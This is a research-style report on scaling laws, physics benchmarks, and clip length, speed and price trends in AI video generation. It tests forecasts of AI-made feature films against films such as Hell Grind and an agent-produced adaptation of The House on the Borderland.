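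The fit also depends on two training settings, the batch size (how much data the model processes before each adjustment) and the learning rate (the size of the adjustment). Yin and colleagues found that video models are more sensitive to both than language models are. When they kept the settings fixed instead of tuning them for each model, the floor fell from 0.4856 to 0.4783, and larger models looked better than they were. At 10^22 FLOP, tuning led to a model with 40% fewer parameters and a similar loss.

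### Applying the law to larger models

Meta's Movie Gen has 30 billion parameters, 28 times as many as the largest model in those checks and 115 times as many as the largest model used for the fit. Its training took at least 2,800 times as much compute as the largest check.

For that much compute, the formulas from Yin and colleagues give a best model size of 17 to 29 billion parameters. It is a range because there are two versions of the formula and Movie Gen's compute is uncertain. The size Meta chose is close to this range, but that is a weak test of the formulas, since the loss barely changes when a model is somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum. Yin and colleagues used clips of 17 frames at 256 × 256 pixels, and they warn that the formulas may need to be refitted for larger models at higher resolution.

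In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained more than 200 models on dashcam-style footage. They fitted a scaling law to models with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, then trained one with 9 billion. Under this law, growing from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, with the same amount of training, would lower the loss by about 10%. The 9-billion-parameter model's loss was within 3.6% of the prediction, so the error was about a third of the expected gain.

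Researchers also disagree about how to use extra compute. Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Chimera* that the best size for a video model grows as compute to the power 0.53 to 0.56. A thousandfold increase in compute would call for a model 39 to 48 times larger, compared with 19 times under the earlier law. The two teams used different model designs, which alone can change how the best size grows with compute. Ge and colleagues' design reached the same training loss as a standard Wan 2.1 model with 7.3 times less compute, a saving of nearly three doublings.

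A forecaster also can't apply a target loss from one study to another, because loss values are comparable only between models that have the same training objective, handle noise in the same way and predict the same kind of compressed data. Besnier and colleagues fitted a loss floor of 0.06, about an eighth of the floor Yin and colleagues fitted, but that ratio doesn't measure the difference in video quality.

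### Why a lower loss is not a new ability

The loss is the squared error in the model's estimate of the direction from noise to clean video, averaged over every position in the clip and many noise levels. A patch of sky therefore counts as much as an equally large patch showing a hand picking up a cup.

Suppose a ball crossing the picture in the five-second Wan clip covers four tokens at each of the 21 time steps, or 84 of the clip's 32,760 tokens. A viewer might notice only the ball, but doubling the model's error on those tokens would raise the total loss by about a quarter of a percent, far less than the 3.6% error in Besnier and colleagues' forecast.

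Ge and colleagues defend loss as the right measure for this stage of training because, unlike other quality scores, it doesn't change with the way the software generates the clip or with later fine-tuning. This is a good reason to use loss when comparing two designs under the same conditions. Yin and colleagues also cite earlier work, including Meta's on Movie Gen, as evidence that loss is a useful proxy for quality. But a forecaster can't determine from any of this the loss at which objects stop vanishing, or whether such a value exists.

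### Familiar scenes, new combinations and new conditions

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested what scale improves. They built a simple two-dimensional simulator in which balls roll, collide and fall according to exact laws. They trained video models from scratch on its output, showed each model the first frames of a new clip, and measured whether the balls moved at the right speed in the video it generated.

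For speeds and sizes within the training range, larger models trained on more videos predicted motion almost perfectly. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022, with the smallest model and 30,000 videos, to 0.012, with a model 14 times larger and 3 million videos. Measuring speeds from the simulator's own videos gives an error of 0.010, so there was little room left to improve.

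For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error inside the range. More training data didn't reliably reduce error outside the range. A mid-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A still larger model, with 456 million parameters, brought no improvement.

The third test used familiar objects in new combinations. Each video contained four of eight object types, such as bars, jars and balls, giving 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten for testing and trained models on some or all of the other 60. Human judges then marked the generated videos that broke the laws of physics.

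| Model size | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 10% |
| 90 million parameters | 60 | 24% |

The three larger models all trained for a million steps with the same batch size, so they used the same training compute. A forecaster counting only FLOP could not have distinguished the model that failed two times in three from the one that failed one time in ten. The sets with more combinations also contained more videos, up to 6 million instead of 600,000, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Model size mattered too, as the last row shows.

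The models seemed to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square. This kind of swap happened in all 1,400 test cases, because the models matched color before shape. Models trained on fast balls rolling in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse for no reason.

These were small models trained on simple shapes, and the result may not hold for commercial systems trained on far more varied video. A larger dataset also covers some conditions that would otherwise be new. When the missing speeds fell in a small gap between speeds in the training data, the model usually got them right. Most film scenes are new combinations of familiar things, so the third test is probably the most relevant to films, though a film can combine far more than eight types of object.

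### Physics tests on commercial models

Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ, a test based on real experiments, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed each of 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, twice from three angles. A model receives the start of a scene, as a single frame or up to three seconds of video, and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real recording in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. A second recording of the same experiment would score 100.

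The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 on physics, and Sora scored the lowest, at 10.0. Yet Sora's clips looked the most real. When the researchers asked an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pick the generated clip from each pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, but with only eight entries, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

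Another reason for Sora's low score was that it often cut to another shot despite instructions to keep the camera still. The test penalizes such cuts heavily.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the Physics-IQ test. Of the test's 198 videos, 69 had unclear or wrong prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The researchers corrected these problems, changed the scoring and tested six models. Scores ranged from 25.3 for P-Video to 34.8 for xAI's Grok Imagine, so even the best was far from 100. The ranking also changed considerably, with Wan 2.2 dropping from first to third.

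The revised scores aren't comparable with those from 2025, but the audit also includes some results under the original prompts and scoring.

| Model | Tested | Original Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | by January 2025 | 10.0 |
| Runway Gen-3 | by January 2025 | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet, given several frames | by January 2025 | 29.5 |
| Sora 2 | October 2025 | 42.8 |
| Sora 2 | December 2025 | 13.5 |
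| Sora 2 | April 2026 | 12.7 |
| Wan 2.2 | 2026 | 35.4 |

By October 2025, Sora's score had more than quadrupled between versions, but two months later most of the gain had disappeared. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but did not explain it. Sora 2's later clips contained unwanted camera movement. Clearer prompts reduced the movement and raised the score, so one possible cause is a change in how the service handled prompts. Two tests of a commercial model under the same name may not measure the same system.

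Newer models have improved on some physical tasks. In ByteDance's own ratings, reported in *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the score for physical phenomena rose from 1.92 for version 1.5 to 3.31 for version 2.0. Kling 3.0 and Sora 2 Pro both scored 2.77, and Veo 3.1 scored 2.33. A developer's ratings of its own product are weak evidence, but in *RigidBench* (2026), an outside test of eight models on the movement of solid objects, the two versions of Seedance 2.0 followed the correct paths most closely. The faster version did slightly better than the full one.

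These results show that physical accuracy can improve quickly from one version to the next. The developers don't disclose how much compute they used, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from compute.

### Veo 3 and tasks it was not trained for

The strongest evidence for optimism comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, then checked whether the resulting video solved a visual problem. They assessed 62 tasks informally and seven with measurements, generating 18,384 videos in all. Veo 3 could outline objects, complete symmetrical patterns and move a dot through a maze, although its developers had not trained it for such tasks. Two of the lead researchers had also helped create Physics-IQ, so they knew about the physics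 failures.

Veo 3 did much better than Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. On 5 × 5 mazes, Veo 3 found a valid path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 2 got the number right about as often as it would by chance, while Veo 3 got it right within ten attempts 93% of the time.

But the gains were uneven. In a test of visual analogies, Veo 3 could apply a change of color or size to a new object. When the change was a reflection or a rotation, both versions did worse than random guessing.

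The maze result also depends on inference compute, since ten attempts use ten times as much as one. More attempts kept helping, with no sign of leveling off. This works when a program or person can recognize the successful attempt. A program can check a maze, but people had to choose among about 64 generations for each finished shot of *Hell Grind*.

The service also complicates the results by rewriting prompts with a language model before Veo receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues thought this language model had probably solved some tasks itself, such as Sudoku. They found that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image.

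Later work supports a more limited version of their conclusion. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning. It found promising results over short stretches, but weaknesses in long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. It judged the model "not yet reliable" on its own. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) covers several systems, and the strongest still performed far below humans. A film depends on long chains of cause and effect, so weakness there matters more to a film forecaster than the success with mazes.

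### Training data and captions

Larger training runs also need more data. Under the two scaling laws, a thousandfold increase in compute calls for roughly 20 to 50 times as many training tokens. Developers can get some of these tokens from longer or higher-resolution versions of the same clips, but they must get the rest by adding new footage or repeating footage they already have.

Repeating training footage works surprisingly well, at least for small models. Besnier and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model on 12.5 million samples, drawn from either 5,500 hours of driving footage or only 55. The loss was 0.0939 with the larger set and 0.0980 with the smaller one, which the model saw about 200 times. The loss got much worse only when they used 5.5 hours of footage, repeated almost 2,000 times. They expect new footage to matter more for larger models that train for longer.

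Driving scenes are fairly similar to one another, though, and the test measured loss. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who wants fewer impossible events should look for footage with new combinations of objects and actions. More footage of the same kind would add few new combinations.

Footage also needs good captions, because a text-to-video model learns from them what a prompt means. OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions for all of Sora's training videos, and found that this improved the match with the prompt and the overall quality. A count of Sora's training FLOP would not reflect this improvement.

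### Measuring quality

Developers can't easily aim for better physics if they don't measure it. Motamed and colleagues point out that the usual scores compare pixels, general appearance or broad statistics, and don't measure whether events are possible. In one of their tests, someone lowers a burning match into water. Each frame of Runway Gen-3's video looked good, but together they showed an impossible sequence in which a candle appeared out of nowhere and the match lit it.

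SSIM, a common score for how closely frames match the true video, can barely change even when videos become much more plausible. In Kang and colleagues' data, the share of implausible videos fell from 67% to 10%, but SSIM rose only from 0.943 to 0.951. In *RigidBench*, SSIM was misleading as a measure of motion accuracy. The Seedance models had the most accurate object paths but the lowest SSIM of all eight models, while Wan 2.2 had the highest SSIM.

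Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. On one set of symmetry puzzles, Veo 3's success rate differed by 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what the model can do. When a forecaster plots such scores over time, some of the improvement may come from testers learning to write better prompts.

Developers now use Physics-IQ to guide their work, and some methods optimize for it directly, so a rising score may partly reflect tuning to the test.

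### What has scaled smoothly

Average error has fallen smoothly with scale in every scaling study described here. For still images, *Abra* (2026) found that both loss and common quality measures changed predictably between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. In Kang and colleagues' simulator, accuracy on familiar kinds of motion also improved steadily until it was almost perfect. A forecaster can reasonably expect larger training runs to keep producing cleaner clips of ordinary scenes.

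The ability to handle new combinations improved greatly, but most of that improvement came without more compute. Predictions of motion outside the training range did not improve with scale. Veo's maze-solving improved sharply within one generation, while its handling of rotations stayed below chance. Two versions with unknown compute are too few to show a trend. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that video models have learned regularities, such as that objects usually fall, but do not treat physical laws as strict limits.

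Scaling laws let a forecaster calculate K for a chosen loss, but only for a particular model design and dataset. No one appears to have published such a law for physical accuracy in realistic video, so K for a scene without impossible events is unknown.

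## Have AI videos become longer, faster and cheaper at the projected rate?

The longest AI video clips are about a fourteenth as long as they would be if clip length had doubled every year since Sora's first demonstration. The published figures for speed and price are too patchy to establish a steady rate. Feature-length AI films still appeared in 2026 because filmmakers edited many short clips together.

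### Clip length since 2022

The first text-to-video models came from companies including Meta, Google and Runway in late 2022, and their clips lasted just a few seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *What's next for generative video*. The table separates what developers demonstrated from what customers could use. Its last column covers videos that a model lengthened by continuing its own output, rather than generating them in a single pass.

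| Date | System | Demonstration | Product, single pass | With extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | First text-to-video models | A few seconds | – | – |
| February 2024 | Sora | 60 s | – | – |
| October 2024 | Movie Gen | 16 s | – | – |
| December 2024 | Sora | – | 20 s | – |
| December 2024 | CausVid | – | – | 14 minutes |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | – | 8 s | – |
| October 2025 | Sora 2 | – | 15 s (25 s for Pro users) | – |
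| February 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | – | 15 s | – |
| May 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash | – | 10 s | – |
| July 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | – | 30 s | Several minutes |
| August 2026 | Wan 3.0 | – | 30 s | – |
| October 2026 | Kling 4.0 | – | 30 s | – |
| October 2026 | LongForcing | – | – | 24 hours |
| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | – | 15 s | 30 s |

The Sora 2 limits come from TechRadar's *OpenAI just gave Sora 2 two big upgrades*, and those for Wan and Kling come from Higgsfield's *What's new*, a log of models and tools that the company adds to its platform. Mediasat, a technology news site, reported the 15-second limit for Omni 1.2 Flash.

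If clip length had doubled every year since OpenAI showed a one-minute Sora video in February 2024, models would now make clips of about seven minutes. Other starting points give very different results, and this one may be too high, because developers choose which clips to show in a demonstration, while a product has to work for every paying user.

| Starting point | Yearly doubling predicts for December 2026 | Doubling time that leads to 30 s |
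|---|---|---|
| Late 2022, assuming 3–5 s | 50–85 s | 15–19 months |
| Sora demonstration, 60 s | 7 minutes | None, since length halved |
| Sora product, 20 s | 80 s | 41 months |
| Veo 3, 8 s | 23 s | 10 months |
| Seedance 2.0, 15 s | 26 s | 10 months |

A forecaster who assumed that clip length would double every year from Veo 3 would have guessed slightly too low. The fairest comparison is probably between the longest product limits in December 2024 and December 2026, which were 20 and 30 seconds. That is a doubling every 41 months, which would put a 90-minute clip more than 25 years away. Extrapolating from the jump between Seedance 2.0 and Seedance 2.5 would have put it less than four years away and predicted clips of about 50 seconds by December 2026. But Kling 4.0 only matched Seedance 2.5's 30 seconds, and Google's latest model makes 15-second clips.

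### Why clips have stayed short

Customers, costs and technical limits could each explain the slow growth, and the evidence doesn't fully separate them.

MIT Technology Review's early 2024 article said that tools made only a few seconds of video at a time mainly because models could not reliably keep a scene the same from frame to frame. Today's models can make longer videos. ByteDance, for example, lets users extend Seedance 2.5's clips to several minutes, though the company admits that complex motion and scenes with several interacting subjects still need work.

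Longer clips also cost more per second. By the formula for full attention, a one-minute clip from a model like Movie Gen would take ten times as much computation as a 16-second one, or 2.7 times as much per second. Google charges a flat rate per second, so it would earn less on each second of a longer clip. The limits on Sora 2 suggest that money mattered there too. The same product made 15 seconds for free users and 25 for Pro subscribers, so the free limit can't have been the most the system could do. (Pro users also got a tool for joining scenes, which may account for part of the difference.)

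Retries add to the cost. Suppose each five-second stretch has an 80% chance of having no visible fault, and faults are independent. A 15-second clip would then be fault-free 51% of the time, and a one-minute clip only 7%. For each fault-free second, a user would have to generate an average of about two seconds of video when making 15-second clips and nearly 15 seconds when making one-minute clips. Even if long clips cost no more per second to generate, each fault-free second would therefore cost more in a long clip than in a short one.

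Many customers have little use for longer clips. MIT Technology Review pointed out that scene-setting shots in feature films mostly last a few seconds, and Google says 15 seconds is enough for a full advertisement. The first 25 minutes of *Hell Grind* contain 253 shots, which average six seconds each, but each prompt produced about 15 seconds of footage. So the editors seem to have used less than half of the footage even from successful clips.

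Weak demand can't fully explain why clip length has grown slowly. Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* listed the 10-second maximum among the model's limitations and promised longer clips, so Google must think some people want them. Cost and reliability probably explain most of the slow growth, with weak demand for long unbroken shots giving developers less reason to improve either. This is hard to confirm because developers don't publish what a clip costs them to generate.

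### Speed

Of the forecasters covered earlier, only Uzwyshyn predicted how the generation rate, R, would change over time. He started from 0.333 in July 2025 and assumed yearly doubling, which gives about 0.9 for December 2026.

Few companies publish speeds for their current models. Apiframe resells access to Seedance 2.5, and its *Seedance API* lists a typical wait of about 300 seconds for clips of 4 to 30 seconds. If a 30-second clip takes that long, R is 0.1, about a ninth of the predicted value. R would be lower for shorter clips if they take just as long.

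But Uzwyshyn started from the fastest leading products, and Seedance 2.5 was built for quality. Veo 3 is a closer match because it also generates sound with the picture. In 2025 it needed about 150 seconds to make an 8-second clip, so R was 0.053. The increase from 0.053 to Seedance 2.5's 0.1 in a little over a year is close to yearly doubling. The comparison is rough, since a reseller's waiting time can include time in a queue.

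Customers can also pay more for speed, as with Higgsfield's Wan 3.0 Prime, which generates faster than the standard version. Running generations in parallel shortens the wait too. Fifteen at once, each at R = 0.1, would produce 90 minutes of footage in an hour.

Making a film takes much longer than rendering it. The 95-minute *Hell Grind* took about two weeks to produce, so the whole production had an R of 0.0047. Uzwyshyn's target of 1.5 is about 320 times faster. Faster models would shorten the wait for each take, but people would still have to write the prompts, choose the takes and edit them.

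### Price

Google Cloud priced Gemini Omni Flash at $0.10 per second of video. On November 5, 2026, Google released Omni 1.2 Flash at $0.07 per second of 720p video, 30% less, Mediasat reported.

The 30% cut, from $0.10 to $0.07, is about half of a halving (log₂(0.10/0.07) = 0.51). The halving time is seven months if measured from July, when the price was already $0.10, and four and a half months if measured from the launch of Omni 1.1 Flash in late August. If Google now leaves the price at $0.07 for a year, the halving time since July will be 30 months. Because prices fall in steps, a halving time calculated from one cut depends mostly on the start date.

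None of the forecasters discussed earlier predicted a price, but Epoch AI's growth rates can be used to estimate how fast costs should fall. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the cost of generating a clip should fall about fourfold a year, halving every six months. Google's price cut is consistent with that rate, but also with many others. Google may also have lowered its price to win customers, whether or not its costs fell.

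The price gap between products is larger than the price cut. Seedance 2.0 cost $0.30 per second at 720p with audio, and its faster version cost $0.24, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. That is more than four times the price of Omni 1.2 Flash. A forecaster who compared Seedance in the spring with Omni in November would conclude that the price of AI video was halving every three to four months, even though most of the difference comes from comparing two companies' products.

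For a filmmaker, the cost per finished second also depends on waste:

cost per finished second = price per generated second × (seconds generated ÷ seconds used).

The hobbyist who made a feature-length film with AI agents in July generated 51,461 seconds of video and used 6,454. That is about eight seconds generated for every one used, or $0.80 per finished second at the price of $0.10 per second. Waste was far higher on *Hell Grind*. If all 16,181 generations for its first 25 minutes were 15 seconds long, the team generated 162 seconds for every second used. At Seedance 2.0's list price, that would come to about $49 per finished second, or $277,000 for the whole film if the rest was equally wasteful. The reported computing bill of $400,000 is therefore plausible.

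Developers are now trying to reduce this waste as well as the price. Seedance 2.5 has a draft mode that lets users generate cheap 480p versions and then pay to render the one they like in 1080p, according to Higgsfield. With Omni 1.2 Flash, users can correct one detail through a follow-up prompt without regenerating the whole clip. If these tools halved the wasted seconds, they would save more on a film than Google's 30% price cut, but a chart of price per second would not show the saving.

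### Higgsfield's ten-minute videos

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that the maximum length of a video on Higgsfield had risen from one minute to ten after the platform adopted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The longer videos are almost certainly assembled from shorter clips, although neither company appears to have said so outright.

IT之家's *AI 长视频时代来临*, a Chinese news article on the announcement, reports that GPT-6 Astra lets creative agents call outside tools for complex work such as 3D modeling. Higgsfield uses these tools to keep characters, scenes and visual details consistent throughout a long video. Its team has used this method to make tutorials longer than ten minutes for its YouTube channel, with much less manual work than before.

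gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026) interpreted the feature differently. It described the change as "longer native generation" and GPT-6 Astra as the "extended video backbone", as if one model produced all ten minutes. But in a guide to using the two systems together, Higgsfield assigns the logic and multi-step orchestration to GPT-6 Astra and the creative assets to its own platform. The video models in Higgsfield's log stop at 30 seconds, so ten minutes would take at least 20 clips.

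Higgsfield's other tools for longer videos work the same way. Content Factory, for example, turns a topic into a video of up to five minutes by writing a script, generating characters and scenes with voiceover, and editing the scenes together. OpenAI reported in January that people were making multi-minute videos with Higgsfield's Cinema Studio. Users could evidently assemble videos longer than a minute before October, so the new feature mainly automates more of the work.

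Treating the announcement as a jump in clip length would badly distort a forecast. Going from 30 seconds to ten minutes takes 4.3 doublings, which would leave only 3.2 more to reach a 90-minute clip. The actual single-pass limit is 30 seconds, so 7.5 doublings remain.

### Feature films by assembly

People have made AI films by joining separately generated shots since at least early 2024. For *Somme Requiem*, a two-and-a-half-minute film about the First World War, human editors joined dozens of shots from a Runway model, color-corrected them and set them to music. MIT Technology Review praised the film's landscapes, but the people in it had mangled fingers and distorted faces, and the reviewer thought it would have become dull if it had been any longer.

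Just over two years later, *Hell Grind* ran for 95 minutes, 38 times as long, which is equivalent to a doubling every five months. Over the same period, the limit on single-pass clips in products rose much less, from a few seconds to between 15 and 25 seconds. Assembled length isn't a measure of the technology, because a patient person could have joined 90 minutes of Runway clips in 2024, although few people would have watched the whole video.

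| Film | Length | People | Production time | Cost | Discarded material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind* | 95 minutes | 15 | About two weeks | Under $500,000 | 98% of generations (first 25 minutes) |
| *Odysseus: The Fall* | 135 minutes | Largely one | Three months | Mid five figures | Not given |
| *Sanxingdui* | About 100 minutes | 17 specialties, headcount not given | More than two years | Over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) | Over 100 versions of the full film |
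| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | Feature length | About 24 to 31 | A year | Not given | Not given |

Screen Daily, a film trade publication, interviewed the *Hell Grind* team. Fifteen directors, cinematographers and editors made the film, most of them in Almaty, Kazakhstan. The two weeks cover only production, and the filmmakers had already developed the idea and script over several years. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, compared the process to a slot machine. Some shots took hundreds of attempts to get the characters in the right places, especially when a scene had several characters.

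The prompts were often around 3,000 words long, according to Creative Bloq. They specified the camera, lens and lighting, and included instructions about gravity and inertia, such as "no floating props". Higgsfield made the film to promote its platform, so it had little reason to count every hour of work in the cost figures it supplied. Those figures include its estimate that a comparable conventional film would cost $50 million.

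*Sanxingdui* is the first fully AI-generated feature to receive a permit for Chinese cinemas, according to the state-run Global Times. Its makers generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images. Reviewers checked the film frame by frame, because images that looked fine on a phone didn't always look good on a cinema screen. The team reworked the whole film at least five times as the tools improved. At first they tested whether some scenes were possible, and later they could concentrate on making them convincing.

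A two-year production therefore gains less from rapid progress than it might seem. The team must either redo earlier work whenever the tools improve or release a film that looks dated. A team that started a year later with better models might finish at about the same time. Epoch AI made the same argument about very long training runs.

CBS News reported that about 31 people worked on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, while TheWrap's *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* gives about two dozen, including a dozen voice actors. The two outlets may have counted different people. ČT24's *První celovečerní AI film v amerických kinech* reports that actors voiced the characters and that people wrote the script and edited the film. The film consists of four connected stories, so each has to stay consistent for less than the full running time.

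TheWrap also describes the film as a first only for cinemas in the United States. ČT24 mentions a Chinese AI film, probably *Sanxingdui*, that opened a few weeks earlier and did badly at the box office. The Motion Picture Academy ruled that the American film couldn't compete for the animation Oscar. CBS News explained that the Academy's rules define animation as a human craft.

*Odysseus: The Fall* is the longest and cheapest of the four. Its director, Ash Koosha, made it largely alone with Kling, according to Fstoppers. The studio announced it in July, two months after *Hell Grind*, and it cost roughly a tenth as much.

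That does not show that costs fell tenfold in two months, because labor and cost depended more on how good the filmmakers wanted the film to be than on its release date. *Hell Grind* took about 30 person-weeks of production and *Odysseus* about 13. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, the most recent, could have taken up to 1,600 if all 31 people had worked for the full year, though the voice actors surely worked far less. To measure how fast assembled films are getting cheaper, a forecaster would need films of similar quality, made at different times, with budgets that cover the same things.

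### A film made mostly by AI agents

In these four productions, people chose the shots and ran the work. The hobbyist's experiment in July 2026 tested how much of that AI agents could do. The hobbyist asked for an adaptation of *The House on the Borderland*, a 1908 horror novel by William Hope Hodgson, and divided the work among twelve models:

1. The language model Claude Fable 5 wrote the storyboard, coordinated the other models and fixed software faults.
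2. Image models made reference pictures and opening frames for the shots.
3. Google's Veo 3.1 generated most of the video, and Gemini Omni Flash made standalone clips.
4. Other models supplied the narration and the soundtrack.
5. Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed the footage, and a speech-recognition model checked the audio.
6. The hobbyist watched each full cut and wrote about 400 lines of corrections for the agents.

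The agents kept 849 of 6,358 clips, or 13%, with an average length of 7.6 seconds. Generating all the footage would have cost $5,146 at Omni Flash's list price, although most of it came from Veo. The language models that planned and checked the film would have cost about as much, roughly $5,000 at list prices, but the hobbyist used $200-a-month subscriptions.

On average, the agents made 7.5 clips for each one they kept, compared with 64 for *Hell Grind*. The gap reflects when each production stopped retrying more than skill at prompting. The *Hell Grind* team could afford to keep trying until a shot worked, while the hobbyist accepted many shots with visible faults because further attempts rarely helped. A shot that had failed once was much more likely than others to fail again.

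That pattern weakens any forecast based on falling prices. If a model can't draw a particular monster or follow a particular action, another attempt will probably fail like the earlier ones. Veo kept turning the novel's pig-like creatures into ordinary pigs, and telling it to leave something out rarely worked. Cheaper video would steadily solve the problem if each attempt independently had a 13% chance of success, because 16 attempts would then produce a good shot about 90% of the time.

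The failures fall into three groups.

Claude wrote a 49-minute storyboard for a novel that takes five hours to read aloud, and a second language model that reviewed it did not flag the length. The agents also misjudged timing within scenes, planning several actions for one eight-second shot or writing 30 seconds of narration for 40 seconds of footage. The planning errors made the pictures worse, because Veo did badly when a prompt contained too much or too little action for the length of the clip.

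Many shots looked physically plausible on their own, but one viewer found almost no continuity between them. Characters pointed out a waterfall while facing away from it. In one scene, a man drank from a bottle, dropped it and ate his glass, which had turned into a cookie.

The agents fixed the most common kinds of error on the hobbyist's list, then treated the job as finished without checking the rest. The hobbyist found the same faults again on the third or fifth viewing. When a clip came back poor, Claude also had trouble telling whether its own instructions or the video model had caused the problem.

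The hobbyist had seen the same faults in short films made with the same system, so length alone didn't cause them. Better tools may be enough to fix some of them. Omni Flash couldn't extend its clips in July, which is one reason the hobbyist relied on Veo. By late August, Google had added extension, and the new version analyzed up to ten seconds of earlier footage, while previous models used only the last second, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. That should help with continuity between shots, but it won't stop a language model from misjudging how long a scene should last.

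More human supervision also seems to help. Another amateur, who made 20-minute anime episodes with Seedance 2.0 and edited them by hand, got noticeably better results than the hobbyist. The hobbyist wasn't sure how much of the difference came from the editing and how much from the more expensive video model.

### What the films mean for the forecasts

All five films meet the definition of an assembled film, rather than a single-pass clip or a good film from one prompt. People chose and arranged the shots in *Hell Grind*, *Odysseus*, *Sanxingdui* and *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. The agent-made film came closest to being made from a single request, but it needed hundreds of human corrections, and its maker still called it a failure.

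Joe Russo predicted in 2023 that there would be a fully AI-generated movie within two years, which was about 13 months too early if an assembled film counts. *Odysseus* is the best evidence so far for Sundar Pichai's expectation that high school students will make AI features, since one person did most of the work on a budget a small group could raise, but we can infer little from it about whether those features will be worth watching.

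Elon Musk promised full movies by the end of 2026. Grok Imagine Video 1.5, the xAI model that Higgsfield added in the autumn, makes clips of up to 15 seconds, so a film would still have to be assembled from clips. ČT24 reports that Musk tried to make a version of the *Odyssey* with his company's tool.

Tianwei Yin expected five-minute videos in 2026 and perhaps hour-long ones soon after. He was right about the method, since the long videos of 2026 came from models that continue their own output. LongForcing's runs reached 24 hours. Among products, ByteDance advertises several minutes for Seedance 2.5, which roughly matches his prediction if repeated extension counts. The single-pass limit is still 30 seconds, a tenth of the length he predicted.

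The deadline for Uzwyshyn's target of making a 90-minute film in an hour is September 2027, but the fastest of these films took two weeks to make.

The agent-made film is most relevant to Scott Alexander's market on a high-quality film made from a prompt by early 2028. FutureSearch thought the most likely way to succeed was for a language model to run the whole production, and the experiment showed that a language model can already produce a feature-length film this way. A hobbyist could afford the cost, and 30-second clips would have been long enough for almost every shot. However, the agents couldn't watch their own film and notice what was wrong with it. A trader who wants to know whether that will change by 2028 would learn more from repeating the experiment with newer models than from extending a chart of clip lengths.

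## Did Moore's law correctly predict computer-animated film?

Moore's law gave a good estimate of when a fully computer-animated film would become affordable, though an earlier guess had been much too optimistic. In the mid-1980s, Pixar's founders expected to wait about five more years for fast enough computers, and Disney offered to pay for *Toy Story* about five years later. The same reasoning worked badly for realistic digital people, because faster computers did not solve the hardest problems.

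### Tenfold every five years

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors per square inch of a chip had doubled every year, as UPI (2002) summarized it. A transistor is a tiny switch. Fitting more of them on a chip makes each one cheaper, and for decades it also made chips faster. Moore later changed the doubling time to two years, though many people use 18 months.

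Alvy Ray Smith, who founded Pixar with Ed Catmull, gave his own version of Moore's law in *The Stuff of Dreams* (Smith, 1998), writing that everything good about computers gets ten times better every five years. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so this is about the same as doubling every 18 months. He tested the rule on the first full-color graphics card his team used, which had cost about $1 million some 20 years earlier. Four tenfold drops should have brought the price down to $100, and it had fallen that far by 1998.

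Over longer periods, the choice between doubling every 18 months and every two years matters a great deal. In RNZ's *Pixar co-founder, Alvy Ray Smith*, Smith predicted that by 2025 computers would be trillions of times more powerful than in 1965. Doubling every 18 months, or growing about tenfold every five years, would make them about a trillion times more powerful over those 60 years, while doubling every two years would make them only about a billion times more powerful. Smith had mentioned in 1998 that the law might slow to doubling every two years, but he chose to ignore the correction.

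### From the first idea to *Toy Story*

In the mid-1970s, while working at the New York Institute of Technology, Smith and Catmull decided to make the first fully digital film. Smith (2002) recalled in *The Reality of Simulated Actors* that it took 20 years, "far longer than originally guessed". The Computer History Museum's *The True History of the Pixel* (2022) reports that no one at the time realized how long it would take.

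Alvy Ray Smith's team knew that a full-length computer-animated film was a long way off. In *Oral History of Alvy Ray Smith* (Spicer, 2010), Smith described a visit from the video artist Ed Emshwiller, who wanted to make a 90-minute computer film in about six months. The team laughed and told him he would be lucky to get a minute and a half.

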